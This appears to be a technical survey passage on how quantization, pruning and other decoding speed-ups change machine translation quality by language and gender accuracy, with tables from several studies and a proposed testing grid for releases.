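An average over all languages can hide a large loss in one language, and it is also hard to interpret. BLEU tends to be lower for languages with many word endings, because one wrong ending makes the whole word count as wrong. COMET's scale also differs from language to language. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita argue that such scores can't be meaningfully averaged across languages. It is safer to compare the quantized model with the full-precision model on the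 same sentences, separately for each language and direction. Even then, a 2-point loss may not be equally serious in Bengali and French, so only large differences between languages mean much.

Each direction needs enough sentences of its own. Gowda estimates the number from the average loss per sentence, *d*, and the standard deviation of the losses, *s*:

N = (1.96 × s / d)²

If the average loss is 0.5 points and the standard deviation is 6, N is about 550. With that many sentences, a real loss of this size would be statistically significant only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly twice as many sentences. The choice of metric matters even more. Gowda estimated that detecting the loss in one of his 4-bit models would take 172 passages with MetricX but about 85,000 with COMET.

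Testing many languages also produces false alarms. In a test of 110 translation directions at the usual 95% level, five or six would seem to have changed even if quantization had no effect. An engineer can retest the flagged directions on new sentences before drawing conclusions.

### M2M-100 in 3,763 directions

Mohammadshahi and colleagues tested their 8-bit version of M2M-100 on FLORES-101, a set of Wikipedia sentences that human translators put into 101 languages. They used spBLEU, a form of BLEU that splits text into tokens with the same program for every language. As mentioned earlier, the average score across 3,763 translation directions fell slightly, from 22.44 to 22.31, but some directions lost a lot while others improved.

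The researchers grouped the language pairs by the amount of training data for whichever language had less, counted in sentence pairs with English. After 8-bit quantization, the losses were small in every group. With 30% of the weights pruned, the groups with less data lost more. The target language mattered more than the source language. The paper's claim that compression drastically harms under-represented languages therefore fits the pruning results well, but with 8-bit quantization it applies only to particular pairs.

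The paper lists five of the pairs that did worst under both quantization and pruning: Catalan to Cebuano, Latvian to Igbo, Arabic to Igbo, Danish to Xhosa and French to Zulu. None of the target languages has much training data. The pairs that improved most include Thai to Vietnamese, Arabic to Urdu and Latvian to Italian.

The test left out most of the directions where one might expect quantization to do harm. Mohammadshahi and colleagues kept only those in which the original model scored above 12, since a drop means little if the translation was already useless. That rule kept about 92% of the directions between languages with more than a million sentence pairs, but only about 15% of those involving a language with 100,000 or fewer. We can therefore learn little about the weakest languages from the small average loss.

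### The sentences that changed most

To see what goes wrong, the researchers also compared single sentences using chrF, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference. They counted a change of more than 0.5 after compression as a loss if the score fell and a win if it rose. With 8-bit quantization, such extreme changes affected fewer than one translation in 10,000 in each direction.

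| Version of M2M-100 | Losing sentences | Winning sentences | Losing sentences in the wrong language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 268 | 308 | 5.2% → 17.5% |
| 30% of weights pruned | 1,521 | 863 | 5.9% → 13.7% |
| 45% of weights pruned | 10,314 | 1,455 | 6.4% → 30.3% |

For the 8-bit model, off-target translations rose from about 14 sentences to about 47. The 17.5% figure is a share of the sentences the researchers chose because their scores had collapsed, not of all output. Switching to another language can easily cause such a collapse.

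Many of the other losing sentences were hallucinations, fluent text that has nothing to do with the source. In one case, an Asturian sentence about traffic flow came out of the 30% pruned model as a remark about the oldest inhabitants of a place. To measure this, Mohammadshahi and colleagues looked at the attention between the source and the translation. Normally each source word gets attention from a few neighboring words of the translation. In a hallucination, words all along the translation attend to the same few source words, so the attention that those words receive is widely spread. The measure is

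λ = spread after compression / spread before compression

A λ above 1 suggests more hallucination. For the 8-bit model, λ was 1.96 on the losing sentences that were still in the right language and 0.52 on the winning ones.

On the winning sentences, the original model often failed in the same way and the compressed model did not. Given an Afrikaans sentence about railway tracks, the original M2M-100 produced a list of vegetables, while the 30% pruned model translated it correctly. Most winning sentences involved languages with a medium amount of training data. Much of that data came from automatic web searches, which sometimes pair a sentence with an unrelated "translation". Mohammadshahi and colleagues suspect that the original model memorized some of these bad pairs and that compression removed what it had memorized.

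They did not test this directly. For 8-bit quantization, chance is an equally good explanation. As with near-ties between genders, rounding could cause hallucinations in some sentences and prevent them in others. The nearly equal numbers of losing and winning sentences fit this explanation. Chance explains the pruning results less well, because pruning broke many more sentences than it repaired.

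### Newer models at 8 bits

Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, tested four language models with 8 to 103 billion parameters on translation to and from English. In the largest, Cohere's Command R+, rounding only the weights to 8 bits changed BLEU by at most 0.2 points in any of nine languages. Rounding the activations too lowered BLEU for translation into English by 0.3 to 0.7 points in all nine. These losses were, in relative terms, slightly larger on average for Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean than for the European languages. The same treatment improved the average score of the 35-billion-parameter Command R. Two Aya 23 models, tested from English into 22 languages, lost at most 0.2 points in any language.

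All of these are languages that the developers had trained the models to handle. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, give results for languages with less data. Their models, built at Tencent for translation, cover 102 languages. Two large language models graded the translations from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points each format gained or lost against the 16-bit original, for 33 main languages and for the low-resource ones:

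| Format | 1.8B, main | 1.8B, low-resource | 7B, main | 7B, low-resource | 30B, main | 30B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | −0.33 | −0.48 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| 8-bit floating point | −1.03 | −1.83 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| 4-bit | −1.28 | −2.55 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| 2-bit | – | – | −0.99 | −1.79 | −0.96 | −2.05 |

Quantizing the models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to 8 bits barely reduced translation quality in either group of languages. The smallest model lost more quality, most of all in low-resource languages, although the integer format did much less harm than the floating-point one. Each figure is an average over many languages, so it could hide a failure in one of them.

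In *PatTransBench*, Su and Cheng (2026) quantized a 7-billion-parameter model for translating patents between Chinese and English, Japanese or Korean. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, BLEU from Japanese into Chinese fell from 48.4 to 44.0, but the average over all six directions fell by only 0.9 because none of the other five lost more than 0.4. A 4-bit version lost nothing in Japanese-to-Chinese translation, so fewer bits aren't always worse.

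It isn't clear how much worse the Japanese–Chinese translations were, because chrF fell by only 0.8 points out of 100. One possible explanation is that a few outputs repeated a phrase many times. BLEU would count the extra words as errors, whereas this version of chrF penalizes missing text more than extra text. Reading the longest outputs would show whether this happened.

### Bengali, Malayalam and Zulu at 4 bits

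Clear, repeated losses for particular languages appear only below 8 bits. Marie and Fujita tested five general-purpense language models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on translation between English and 55 languages. They rounded only the weights and did not test 8-bit precision. They report scores for six languages with different scripts and amounts of training data.

They compared four quantizers. AWQ chooses its scales to protect the weights that matter most for large activations. BitsAndBytes uses unevenly spaced values that suit a bell-shaped distribution of weights, and needs no sample text. GGUF rounds weights in small groups and treats the important ones more carefully. AutoRound learns whether to round each weight up or down. For Llama 3.1 8B translating into English, these are the changes in COMET with 4 bits:

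| | French | Japanese | Polish | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 81.6 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 58.4 |
| AWQ | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.8 | −4.0 | −9.3 | −1.4 |
| BitsAndBytes | −0.3 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −7.7 | −9.7 | −2.1 |
| GGUF | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −4.2 | −3.0 | −0.6 |
| AutoRound | −0.4 | −1.6 | −0.6 | −11.2 | −4.7 | −1.4 |

French users would notice little difference, but scores for Bengali and Malayalam fell sharply with most of the quantizers. The loss also depended on the direction of translation. The same four versions lost only 1.0 to 2.6 points from English into Bengali, so testing only that direction would have missed most of the damage.

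Larger models usually lost less, but not with every quantizer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 lost at most 0.6 points when translating into English from any of the six languages with AWQ, GGUF or AutoRound, but with BitsAndBytes it lost 4.4 points from Bengali and 6.2 from Zulu. BitsAndBytes had been competitive on the 8-billion-parameter models in many translation directions, so a good result on a small model doesn't guarantee one on a larger model.

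This may explain why studies of other tasks disagree. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B with the kind of quantization that GGUF files use, and found no disproportionate harm to languages other than English on a general knowledge and reasoning test. This combination of model and quantizer also held up well in translation. By contrast, *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) rounded two 3-billion-parameter models to 3 bits. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English.

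The results also depend on the test text. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), a small Qwen model lost 1 percentage point of accuracy on everyday reasoning questions written in Swahili, but 11.65 points on questions translated into Swahili. Marie and Fujita's tests of translation into English also start from translated text, because the test set was originally written in English. Their results may therefore not hold exactly for text originally written in Bengali.

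### Do the weakest languages lose most?

Marie and Fujita conclude that the worse a language's original score, the more it loses. Their 2-bit results for translation from English mostly support this. The table shows the changes in COMET with GGUF, with the original scores in brackets:

| Model | Japanese | French | Polish | Bengali | Malayalam | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −11.0 (80.4) | −8.0 (74.2) | −16.5 (64.7) | −19.3 (50.1) | −12.2 (35.9) | +3.9 (27.3) |
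| Qwen3-8B | −2.0 (85.7) | −1.6 (80.8) | −6.1 (78.6) | −16.2 (76.1) | −17.3 (57.9) | −4.3 (42.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8.9 (81.6) | −4.3 (77.7) | −11.2 (78.0) | −29.4 (75.6) | −18.6 (57.9) | −10.0 (45.5) |
| Qwen3-32B | −1.1 (87.1) | −1.2 (81.7) | −3.7 (81.8) | −5.3 (80.0) | −9.3 (65.4) | −10.9 (54.9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.4 (85.6) | −1.2 (81.0) | −1.9 (82.9) | −2.0 (80.9) | −4.4 (67.6) | −8.8 (67.5) |

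Zulu is the main exception. It has the lowest original score in every row, but it had the largest loss only in the two largest models. The smaller models could hardly translate into Zulu before quantization, so their scores could not fall much further. A small loss can therefore mean either that quantization did little harm or that the translations were already unusable, and readers need the original score to tell which.

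The original score doesn't fully explain the losses, either. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali started only about 2 points below French but lost 25 points more than French did. The language's script and its share of the training data may both matter, but this study can't separate their effects.

The losses also depend on the quantizer. With AutoRound at 2 bits, Qwen3-8B's score for translation into Japanese fell from 85.7 to 47.0, whereas Japanese lost only 2 points with GGUF. Part of this difference may come from how many bits each format actually stores. The 2-bit versions of Hy-MT3 lost only about 2 points on low-resource languages. The graders and the format were different, and Hy-MT3 also had special training for those languages and translated them well before quantization.

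In the Marchisio study, the link with training data was likewise stronger at lower precision. The researchers did not know how much text in each language Command R+ was trained on, so they used the amounts in a public web collection instead. Across nine languages, those amounts accounted for 24% of the variation in losses with 8-bit weights and 63% with the coarser of two 4-bit methods.

### When the score hides a failure

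COMET is least reliable where the translations are worst. Marie and Fujita point out that it can give high scores to empty output, text that isn't a translation, or text left in the source language. After 2-bit quantization, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score for translation into Zulu rose by 3.9 points, which is more likely a quirk of the metric than an improvement.

Their results for Llama 3.1 8B from Bengali into English show how much COMET can understate a failure. In a run with greedy search, the two metrics gave these scores:

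| Version | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4 | 32.6 |
| 4-bit GGUF | 67.5 | 18.7 |
| 2-bit GGUF | 70.0 | 34.3 |

The 4-bit version lost 7% of its COMET score but 43% of its chrF score. The large drop in chrF suggests that much of the output was no longer an English translation, although the paper doesn't describe the output. The 2-bit version did better on both metrics. Marie and Fujita ran the comparison several times, using different calibration text in some runs, and the 2-bit version had the higher COMET score each time. A model can therefore translate badly at one precision and better at a lower one, so testing only the most compressed version isn't enough.

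A language-identification program can catch output in the wrong language, and a length check can catch endless repetition. Su and Cheng asked their patent model to translate one fixed text into each of 38 languages and read the results. The original and 8-bit versions both failed in the same four languages. In Tamil, for example, the word for "moreover" appeared 1,949 times, and in Uyghur the model translated the instruction instead of the text. One 4-bit version translated properly into Tamil, Mongolian and Uyghur but failed in Gujarati. Every version had passed an automatic check for empty output in all 38 languages. With one text per language, these failures may appear or disappear by chance, but they are easy to find by reading the output.

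### What human raters noticed

Automatic scores may also miss smaller changes that people notice. Marchisio and colleagues showed native speakers pairs of answers to 150 difficult prompts, one from the original Command R+ and one from a quantized version, and asked which they preferred. The prompts called for open-ended answers, not translations. With 4-bit weights, the researchers report a drop in the human evaluation of 16.6% in French and 16.0% in Japanese, compared with only 0.3% and 1.7% on automatic tests.

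These percentages measure different things. The human figure compares the quantized model's share of wins with the 50% expected from two equal models, so a drop of 16.6% means that it won about 42% of the comparisons. People could prefer the original that often even if its answers were only slightly better. With 150 prompts, the standard error of the win share is about 4 percentage points, or 8% on the paper's scale, so both drops are only about two standard errors. On a second, easier set of prompts, the French result was again negative (−9.4%), but the Japanese raters slightly preferred the 4-bit model.

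With 8-bit weights, the results on the difficult prompts ranged from −12.0% in Korean to +7.4% in Japanese. On the easier prompts, Korean was even and Japanese rose to +12.0%. All of these differences could be due to chance, so the ratings don't show that 8-bit weights harm any of these languages, but they are too noisy to rule out a modest loss. None of these studies asked native speakers to rate translations from a quantized model. Such ratings would be most useful for languages like Zulu, where the automatic scores are weakest.

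## Separating the effects when several speed-ups are combined

Companies usually combine several speed-ups. Firefox translates web pages on the user's own computer, so its models must be very small. *Training efficient neural network models for Firefox Translations* (Mozilla, 2022) describes how engineers train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher" (distillation), then store the student's weights as 8-bit integers. In *Machine Translation and data at Mozilla*, Pavlov (2025) gives a typical model size of 20 to 35 megabytes, with 43 languages in production, and reports a 1% to 5% difference from Google Translate in COMET, a measure of translation quality.

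Guta, Petrick and Polák (2025), in *The Green KNIGHT*, combined even more speed-ups, and measured average quality and speed after each one. They wanted to keep at least 90% of the original quality. These are some of their steps for English to German:

| Model | BLEU | COMET | Words per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, beam size 8) | 35.3 | 85.3 | 76 |
| With greedy search | 34.3 | 85.0 | 629 |
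| Also with 8-bit quantization | 34.4 | 84.8 | 1,100 |
| Also with 21 encoder layers and 3 decoder layers | 34.2 | 84.9 | 1,900 |
| The same with 23 and 1 | 33.7 | 83.4 | 2,300 |
| The same with 6 and 1 | 33.0 | 82.3 | 4,800 |

Combining distillation with a narrower, simpler decoder made the model up to 117 times as fast as the original, with a 9% loss in BLEU.

To check for gender errors, a tester needs to run the model with each change alone and with all the changes combined. The combined run shows what users get, but not which change to undo. The separate runs can't replace it, because the losses can overlap or make each other worse. Renduchintala and colleagues did both kinds of run, with greedy search, 8-bit quantization and two changes to the decoder.

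### Average attention and shallow decoders

Suppose a model has written *Mi hermana es* ("My sister is") and now has to choose between *médico* and *médica*. An ordinary decoder calculates a new weight for each earlier word at every step, so it can concentrate on *hermana*. An average attention network gives every earlier token the same weight. After *j* tokens, it computes

average = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yⱼ) / j

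where each *y* is the list of numbers that represents one token. The program keeps a running sum, so at each step it only has to add the newest token and divide. A small network then processes the average, and a gate controls how much of it to mix with the newest token. The decoder still uses ordinary attention for the source sentence.

In *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network*, Zhang, Xiong and Su (2018) reported almost no loss of quality from English to German, where BLEU fell from 26.37 to 26.31. Their model was 3.7 times as fast as the ordinary one at a beam size of 4. In the 2021 study, average attention made decoding only 1.2 times as fast in Spanish and 1.4 times as fast in German. The gain probably depends on how efficiently the software runs ordinary attention.

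A shallow decoder saves time because each new token passes through fewer layers. *Deep Encoder, Shallow Decoder* (Kasai, Pappas and colleagues, 2020) compared models with different numbers of layers, all trained by distillation. Cutting a German model from 6 decoder layers to 1 made it 2.6 times as fast for single sentences but lowered BLEU from 28.3 to 27.4. With 12 encoder layers and 1 decoder layer, the model kept most of that speed and recovered the lost quality. *An Efficient Transformer Decoder with Compressed Sub-layers* (2021) found that distillation isn't essential, since a model with 12 encoder and 2 decoder layers was twice as fast as one with 6 of each and translated just as well.

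These results are for models with one target language. *Multilingual Neural Machine Translation with Deep Encoder and Multiple Shallow Decoders* (2022) found that a shallow decoder maintained translation quality from many languages into one but reduced it from one language into many. Using several shallow decoders removed the loss and still made decoding 1.8 times as fast.

These are the SimpleGEN results for both changes, with the gender gap again calculated from the four groups:

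| Model (encoder and decoder layers) | BLEU | Men, male-stereotyped jobs | Women, male-stereotyped jobs | Men, female-stereotyped jobs | Women, female-stereotyped jobs | Gender gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, original (6 and 6) | 33.2 | 88.2 | 41.7 | 48.1 | 69.4 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| Spanish, average attention | 32.9 | 85.6 | 33.6 | 44.3 | 67.4 | 22.8 | 40.8 |
| Spanish, 10 and 2 | 32.9 | 84.6 | 35.9 | 41.7 | 67.3 | 19.8 | 39.8 |
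| Spanish, 6 and 2 | 32.7 | 85.1 | 33.8 | 46.3 | 66.0 | 23.7 | 39.0 |
| German, original (6 and 6) | 27.2 | 74.2 | 31.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| German, average attention | 27.1 | 75.3 | 23.9 | 47.4 | 58.0 | 27.3 | 35.5 |
| German, 10 and 2 | 27.1 | 73.8 | 26.5 | 46.7 | 57.7 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| German, 6 and 2 | 27.0 | 73.5 | 30.3 | 44.6 | 56.6 | 21.7 | 31.0 |

Average attention lowered BLEU by only 0.3 points in Spanish and 0.1 in German. But accuracy fell by about 8 points in both languages for women in male-stereotyped occupations, and by 4 to 5 points for men in female-stereotyped occupations. In German, accuracy rose slightly for people whose gender fits the stereotype. Average attention therefore seems to make the model rely more on stereotypes, whereas 8-bit quantization in German mainly made it default to masculine forms more often.

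The equal weights might explain this, because they make it harder to pick out *hermana* among the earlier words. Comparing templates would test this explanation. In 19 of the 34, the occupation comes before the gendered word, as in "That physician is a funny lady", so the translation usually contains no earlier gendered noun for the decoder to attend to. If women lose just as much accuracy in those 19 as in the others, the explanation must be different.

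The shallow decoders also widened the stereotype gap in both languages. The model with 10 encoder and 2 decoder layers hardly changed the gender gap. With 6 encoder and 2 decoder layers, the gender gap grew by 3.6 points in Spanish and shrank by 2.3 points in German. In German, men in female-stereotyped occupations lost 7.7 points, while women lost little.

Average attention and shallow decoders both need newly trained networks, so chance differences between training runs affect these results too. If accuracy for a group varies between runs with a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the difference between two designs with three runs each is

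s × √(2/3)

If *s* is 3 points, that is 2.4 points, and a loss of 8 points would be convincing. If *s* is 6, it is 4.9 points, and the same loss could be chance. Renduchintala and colleagues don't report *s*. Average attention and the model with 10 and 2 layers each caused similar losses in Spanish and German, so chance is a less likely explanation. The losses from the model with 6 and 2 layers differed much more between the two languages.

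### Results for the full combination

The study's second set of results adds speed-ups one after another. These include a model with 10 encoder layers and 2 decoder layers, then one with 6 and 2. A model can't have both configurations, so the second must replace the first.

| Model | Seconds | BLEU | Men, male-stereotyped jobs | Women, male-stereotyped jobs | Men, female-stereotyped jobs | Women, female-stereotyped jobs |
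|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, original | 3,663 | 33.2 | 88.2 | 41.7 | 48.1 | 69.4 |
| Greedy search | 2,653 | 32.7 | 86.6 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 68.4 |
| Plus average attention | 1,972 | 32.5 | 83.7 | 34.9 | 44.0 | 67.4 |
| Plus 10 and 2 layers | 1,164 | 32.1 | 86.8 | 31.7 | 43.2 | 57.1 |
| 6 and 2 layers instead | 1,166 | 31.9 | 86.0 | 36.3 | 46.8 | 66.9 |
| Plus 8-bit quantization | 680 | 31.1 | 82.3 | 29.5 | 43.4 | 58.7 |
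| German, original | 3,653 | 27.2 | 74.2 | 31.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| Greedy search | 2,505 | 26.7 | 73.5 | 29.7 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| Plus average attention | 2,177 | 26.3 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 48.1 | 54.6 |
| Plus 10 and 2 layers | 1,332 | 25.8 | 73.0 | 22.2 | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| 6 and 2 layers instead | 1,153 | 25.7 | 71.6 | 19.9 | 43.0 | 53.9 |
| Plus 8-bit quantization | 733 | 24.7 | 70.3 | 14.8 | 36.7 | 46.3 |

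The full combination cut decoding time by about 80%. BLEU fell by 6.3% in Spanish and 9.2% in German, while accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences fell by 22.3% and 41.3%, respectively. The Spanish accuracy loss of 22.3% is relative to the greedy-search result, which was slightly better than the original model's. Relative to the original model, the loss is 21.0%.

In Spanish, accuracy fell by 11.6 points for women as a whole and 5.4 points for men. In German, it fell by 14.6 and 8.5 points. The gender gap widened by 6.2 points in both languages. In German, the fastest model gave only about one in seven women in male-stereotyped occupations the correct gender.

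### Do the separate losses add up?

If speed-ups act independently, the loss from the combination should be close to the sum of the separate losses. For women in male-stereotyped occupations in German, greedy search alone cost 1.9 points, average attention 7.7, the 6-and-2 model 1.3 and quantization 7.0. The sum is 17.9, and the observed loss was 16.8. The same calculation for every group gives:

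| Loss (points) | Spanish, sum | Spanish, observed | German, sum | German, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, male-stereotyped jobs | 7.5 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Women, male-stereotyped jobs | 19.4 | 12.2 | 17.9 | 16.8 |
| Men, female-stereotyped jobs | 5.5 | 4.7 | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| Women, female-stereotyped jobs | 8.8 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| BLEU | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Adding up the separate effects predicts the combined effect fairly well, except in Spanish for women in male-stereotyped occupations, where accuracy fell 7 points less than expected. Most of that difference comes from reducing the layers to 6 and 2, which lowered accuracy by 7.9 points in the original model but raised it by 1.4 points when the model already had average attention. Greedy search and average attention together lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

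Average attention and a shallow decoder may do some of the same damage, in which case combining them would do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. However, this overlap didn't appear in German, and chance differences between training runs, which might be large, could also explain the Spanish result. For Spanish women in female-stereotyped occupations, the combined model with 10 and 2 layers scored almost 10 points lower than the one with 6 and 2. With seven occupations and three training runs, two occupations that went completely wrong in one run each could produce a difference of that size.

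The effects of combined speed-ups are also unlikely to add up exactly, because accuracy can't fall below zero. For women in the German translations, adding the losses in percentage points predicts 13.7% accuracy, while assuming that each speed-up removes a fixed share of the correct translations predicts 16.8%. The actual result was 14.8%. For women in the Spanish translations, the actual accuracy of 29.5% is higher than either method predicts.

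Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization*, ran the same kind of check on language models that they had both pruned and quantized. Pruning half the weights of Llama 2 7B raised its perplexity from 5.12 to 6.31, and 8-bit quantization alone raised it to 5.19. Adding the two increases would give 6.38, but pruning and then quantizing the model gave 6.94, and quantizing it first gave 8.13. Most of their other combinations also did worse than the sum of the separate effects, though often only slightly. An engineer therefore can't assume that a combination of speed-ups is harmless because each one is harmless on its own.

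Quantization is the last step in the 2021 combination, so we can compare its effect there with its effect on the original model. This is the cleanest comparison in the combined results because the trained network is the same before and after quantization.

| Effect of 8-bit quantization (points) | Spanish, alone | Spanish, last | German, alone | German, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
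| Women, male-stereotyped jobs | −4.5 | −6.8 | −7.0 | −5.1 |
| All women | −3.7 | −7.3 | −7.0 | −6.1 |
| All men | −0.1 | −3.6 | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Gender gap | +3.6 | +3.8 | +3.1 | +2.8 |

In Spanish, quantization lowered accuracy for women by twice as much in the combined model as in the original, so testing it alone would have understated the harm. But quantization widened the gender gap by about 3 to 4 points in all four comparisons. This is the study's most consistent result, although all four comparisons use the same 18 occupations.

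Quantization can also interact with the way a program chooses words. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita translated into English with three versions of Llama 3.1 8B at five sampling temperatures. They found no strong interaction, because the versions kept the same order of quality at every temperature. These are the changes in COMET when the temperature rose from 0 (greedy search) to 0.8:

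| Version | Japanese | French | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4-bit | −1.1 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| 2-bit | −2.1 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

At 4 bits, the losses from quantization and temperature add up. At 2 bits, the higher temperature did slightly more damage in all three languages. These are average quality scores, and English rarely marks the gender of an occupation, so gender errors could behave differently. Marie and Fujita mention early experiments in which beam search turned small rounding errors into larger changes in sentence structure, but they give no figures. A team that uses beam search should therefore test quantization with its own beam size.

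### Does gender accuracy fall faster than BLEU?

The main claim of Renduchintala and colleagues is that gender accuracy falls much faster than BLEU. To support it, they plot the percentage lost in each score against the percentage of decoding time saved, for all 56 settings in each language. BLEU and accuracy on pro-stereotypical sentences fell at about the same rate, while accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences fell much faster.

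Percentages exaggerate losses from a low starting value. With the full combination of speed-ups, Spanish lost 7.8 points on pro-stereotypical sentences and 9.3 on anti-stereotypical ones. These losses are similar in points, but they are 10% and 21% of the starting values. In German, on either scale, the loss was clearly larger for anti-stereotypical sentences, at 16.4 points compared with 6.7 for pro-stereotypical ones.

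The choice of percentage can even reverse the ranking of the groups. The next table compares the relative fall in correct translations with the relative rise in all other results, for the full Spanish combination:

| Group | Accuracy | Loss in points | Fall in correct translations | Rise in other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, male-stereotyped jobs | 88.2% → 82.3% | 5.9 | 7% | 50% |
| Women, male-stereotyped jobs | 41.7% → 29.5% | 12.2 | 29% | 21% |
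| Men, female-stereotyped jobs | 48.1% → 43.4% | 4.7 | 10% | 9% |
| Women, female-stereotyped jobs | 69.4% → 58.7% | 10.7 | 15% | 35% |

Errors and inconclusive results rose by the largest proportion for men in male-stereotyped occupations, because this group had so few to begin with. In percentage points, accuracy fell about twice as much for women as for men in both sets of occupations.

Comparing any of these percentages with BLEU is also difficult because, as Marie and Fujita point out, neither BLEU nor COMET is an interval scale, so a one-point loss doesn't mean the same change in quality everywhere on the scale. The result also depends on which score we choose. In the English–German model of Guta and colleagues, greedy search lowered BLEU by 2.8% and COMET by 0.4%. A gender loss of 5% would be almost twice the BLEU loss and more than ten times the COMET loss.

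The paper also contradicts itself on how closely BLEU follows accuracy on pro-stereotypical sentences. For single speed-ups in Spanish, the text puts the largest relative loss in this accuracy at 1.5%, similar to the loss in BLEU. The table gives 3.9%, which matches the underlying scores, and 1.5% is the loss in BLEU. Even pro-stereotypical accuracy therefore fell more than twice as much as BLEU in relative terms.

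Another weakness of the plot is that it puts very different speed-ups on one line according to the time they save. In German, greedy search and average attention save similar amounts of time but affect women in male-stereotyped occupations very differently. Comparing the 56 settings in pairs would be more informative. There are 28 pairs that differ only in quantization, and the average difference within them is the effect of quantization across all the designs and both beam sizes. The effects of greedy search and average attention could be calculated the same way, but the paper doesn't list the scores needed for these calculations.

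The results show only that the full combination harmed women more than men in both languages, and that the drop in BLEU did not reflect this difference.

### Comparing with a slow model of equal quality

The fastest models also translate less well in general, and any weaker model might make more gender errors, whether it is fast or not. The study has no control for this. A suitable one would be a slow model with the same average quality as the fast one. An engineer could train the original design on less data until its BLEU score matched, and run it with the original beam size and full precision. The loss then splits into two parts:

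speed-up's own effect = accuracy of the slow control − accuracy of the fast model

effect of lower quality = accuracy of the original − accuracy of the slow control

Suppose the original model gets the gender right for 42% of women, the fast model for 30% and the control for 38%. Lower quality in general then accounts for 4 of the 12 points lost, and the speed-up for the other 8. If the control also scored 30%, the speed-up would do no more harm than any other change that made the model equally weak. In both cases the fast model gets the gender right for only 30% of women, so the control helps to explain the loss but doesn't make it any less harmful to them.

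Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2022), in *On the Dynamics of Gender Learning in Speech Translation*, give a reason to expect some loss of accuracy on feminine forms from lower quality alone. After every pass through the training data, they tested systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. The systems had largely learned masculine forms after 15% of the training, but their accuracy on feminine forms was still rising near the end, long after BLEU had begun to level off. If a weaker model resembles a less trained one, it could lose feminine forms first.

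That comparison is of limited use for occupations. Much of the late, unsteady improvement came from first-person sentences such as "I am a teacher", which don't state the speaker's gender. When the sentence did state it, accuracy rose fairly steadily for both genders, though it stayed lower for feminine forms. Accuracy on feminine nouns hardly improved during training.

The same study shows that equal BLEU doesn't guarantee equal gender accuracy. Two systems for Spanish scored 27.4 and 27.2, but the first got 49% of feminine forms right and the second 59%. They differed only in whether they generated text as pieces of words or as single characters. One control model is therefore not enough. It would be better to make at least two by weakening the slow model in different ways, for example with less training data and with noisier data, and see whether the results agree. Stopping training early,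 as Roberts and colleagues did to match BLEU scores, is a poor choice here because it may remove the forms that a model learns last.

In the 2021 results, greedy search and 8-bit quantization lowered the Spanish model's BLEU score equally, but only quantization clearly lowered accuracy for women. Lower average quality can't explain that difference, so at least part of it must come from the kind of speed-up.

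### A testing grid for a release

With four speed-ups that are each either on or off, there are 16 possible settings. Only average attention and the shallow decoder need training, so four trained networks are enough for all 16. The grid looks like this:

| Trained network | Beam search, full precision | Greedy search, full precision | Beam search, 8-bit | Greedy search, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
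| Original | Starting point | Greedy search alone | Quantization alone | Optional |
| Average attention | Average attention alone | Optional | Optional | All except the shallow decoder |
| Shallow decoder | Shallow decoder alone | Optional | Optional | All except average attention |
| Both changes | Optional | All except quantization | All except greedy search | Full combination |

The ten named settings show the effect of each speed-up twice, once on its own and once when added last. If the two figures agree, the team can treat that speed-up as independent of the others. If they don't, the optional settings help identify which other speed-up it interacts with. A team that uses distillation should add it as another on-or-off choice, because distillation also means training a new network.

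Each network needs at least three training runs with different random seeds. Using five instead of three would reduce the standard error from 2.4 to 1.9 points if runs vary by 3 points. The team should always compare greedy search and quantization within the same trained network. It also needs to run the baseline twice to see how many translations change between identical runs.

For every setting, the report should give:

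- the decoding time and the average quality score
- the percentages of correct, incorrect and inconclusive translations for each of the four groups
- the gender gap and the stereotype gap in percentage points
- the change for each occupation
- for a multilingual model, the quality score and the share of off-target output for each language.

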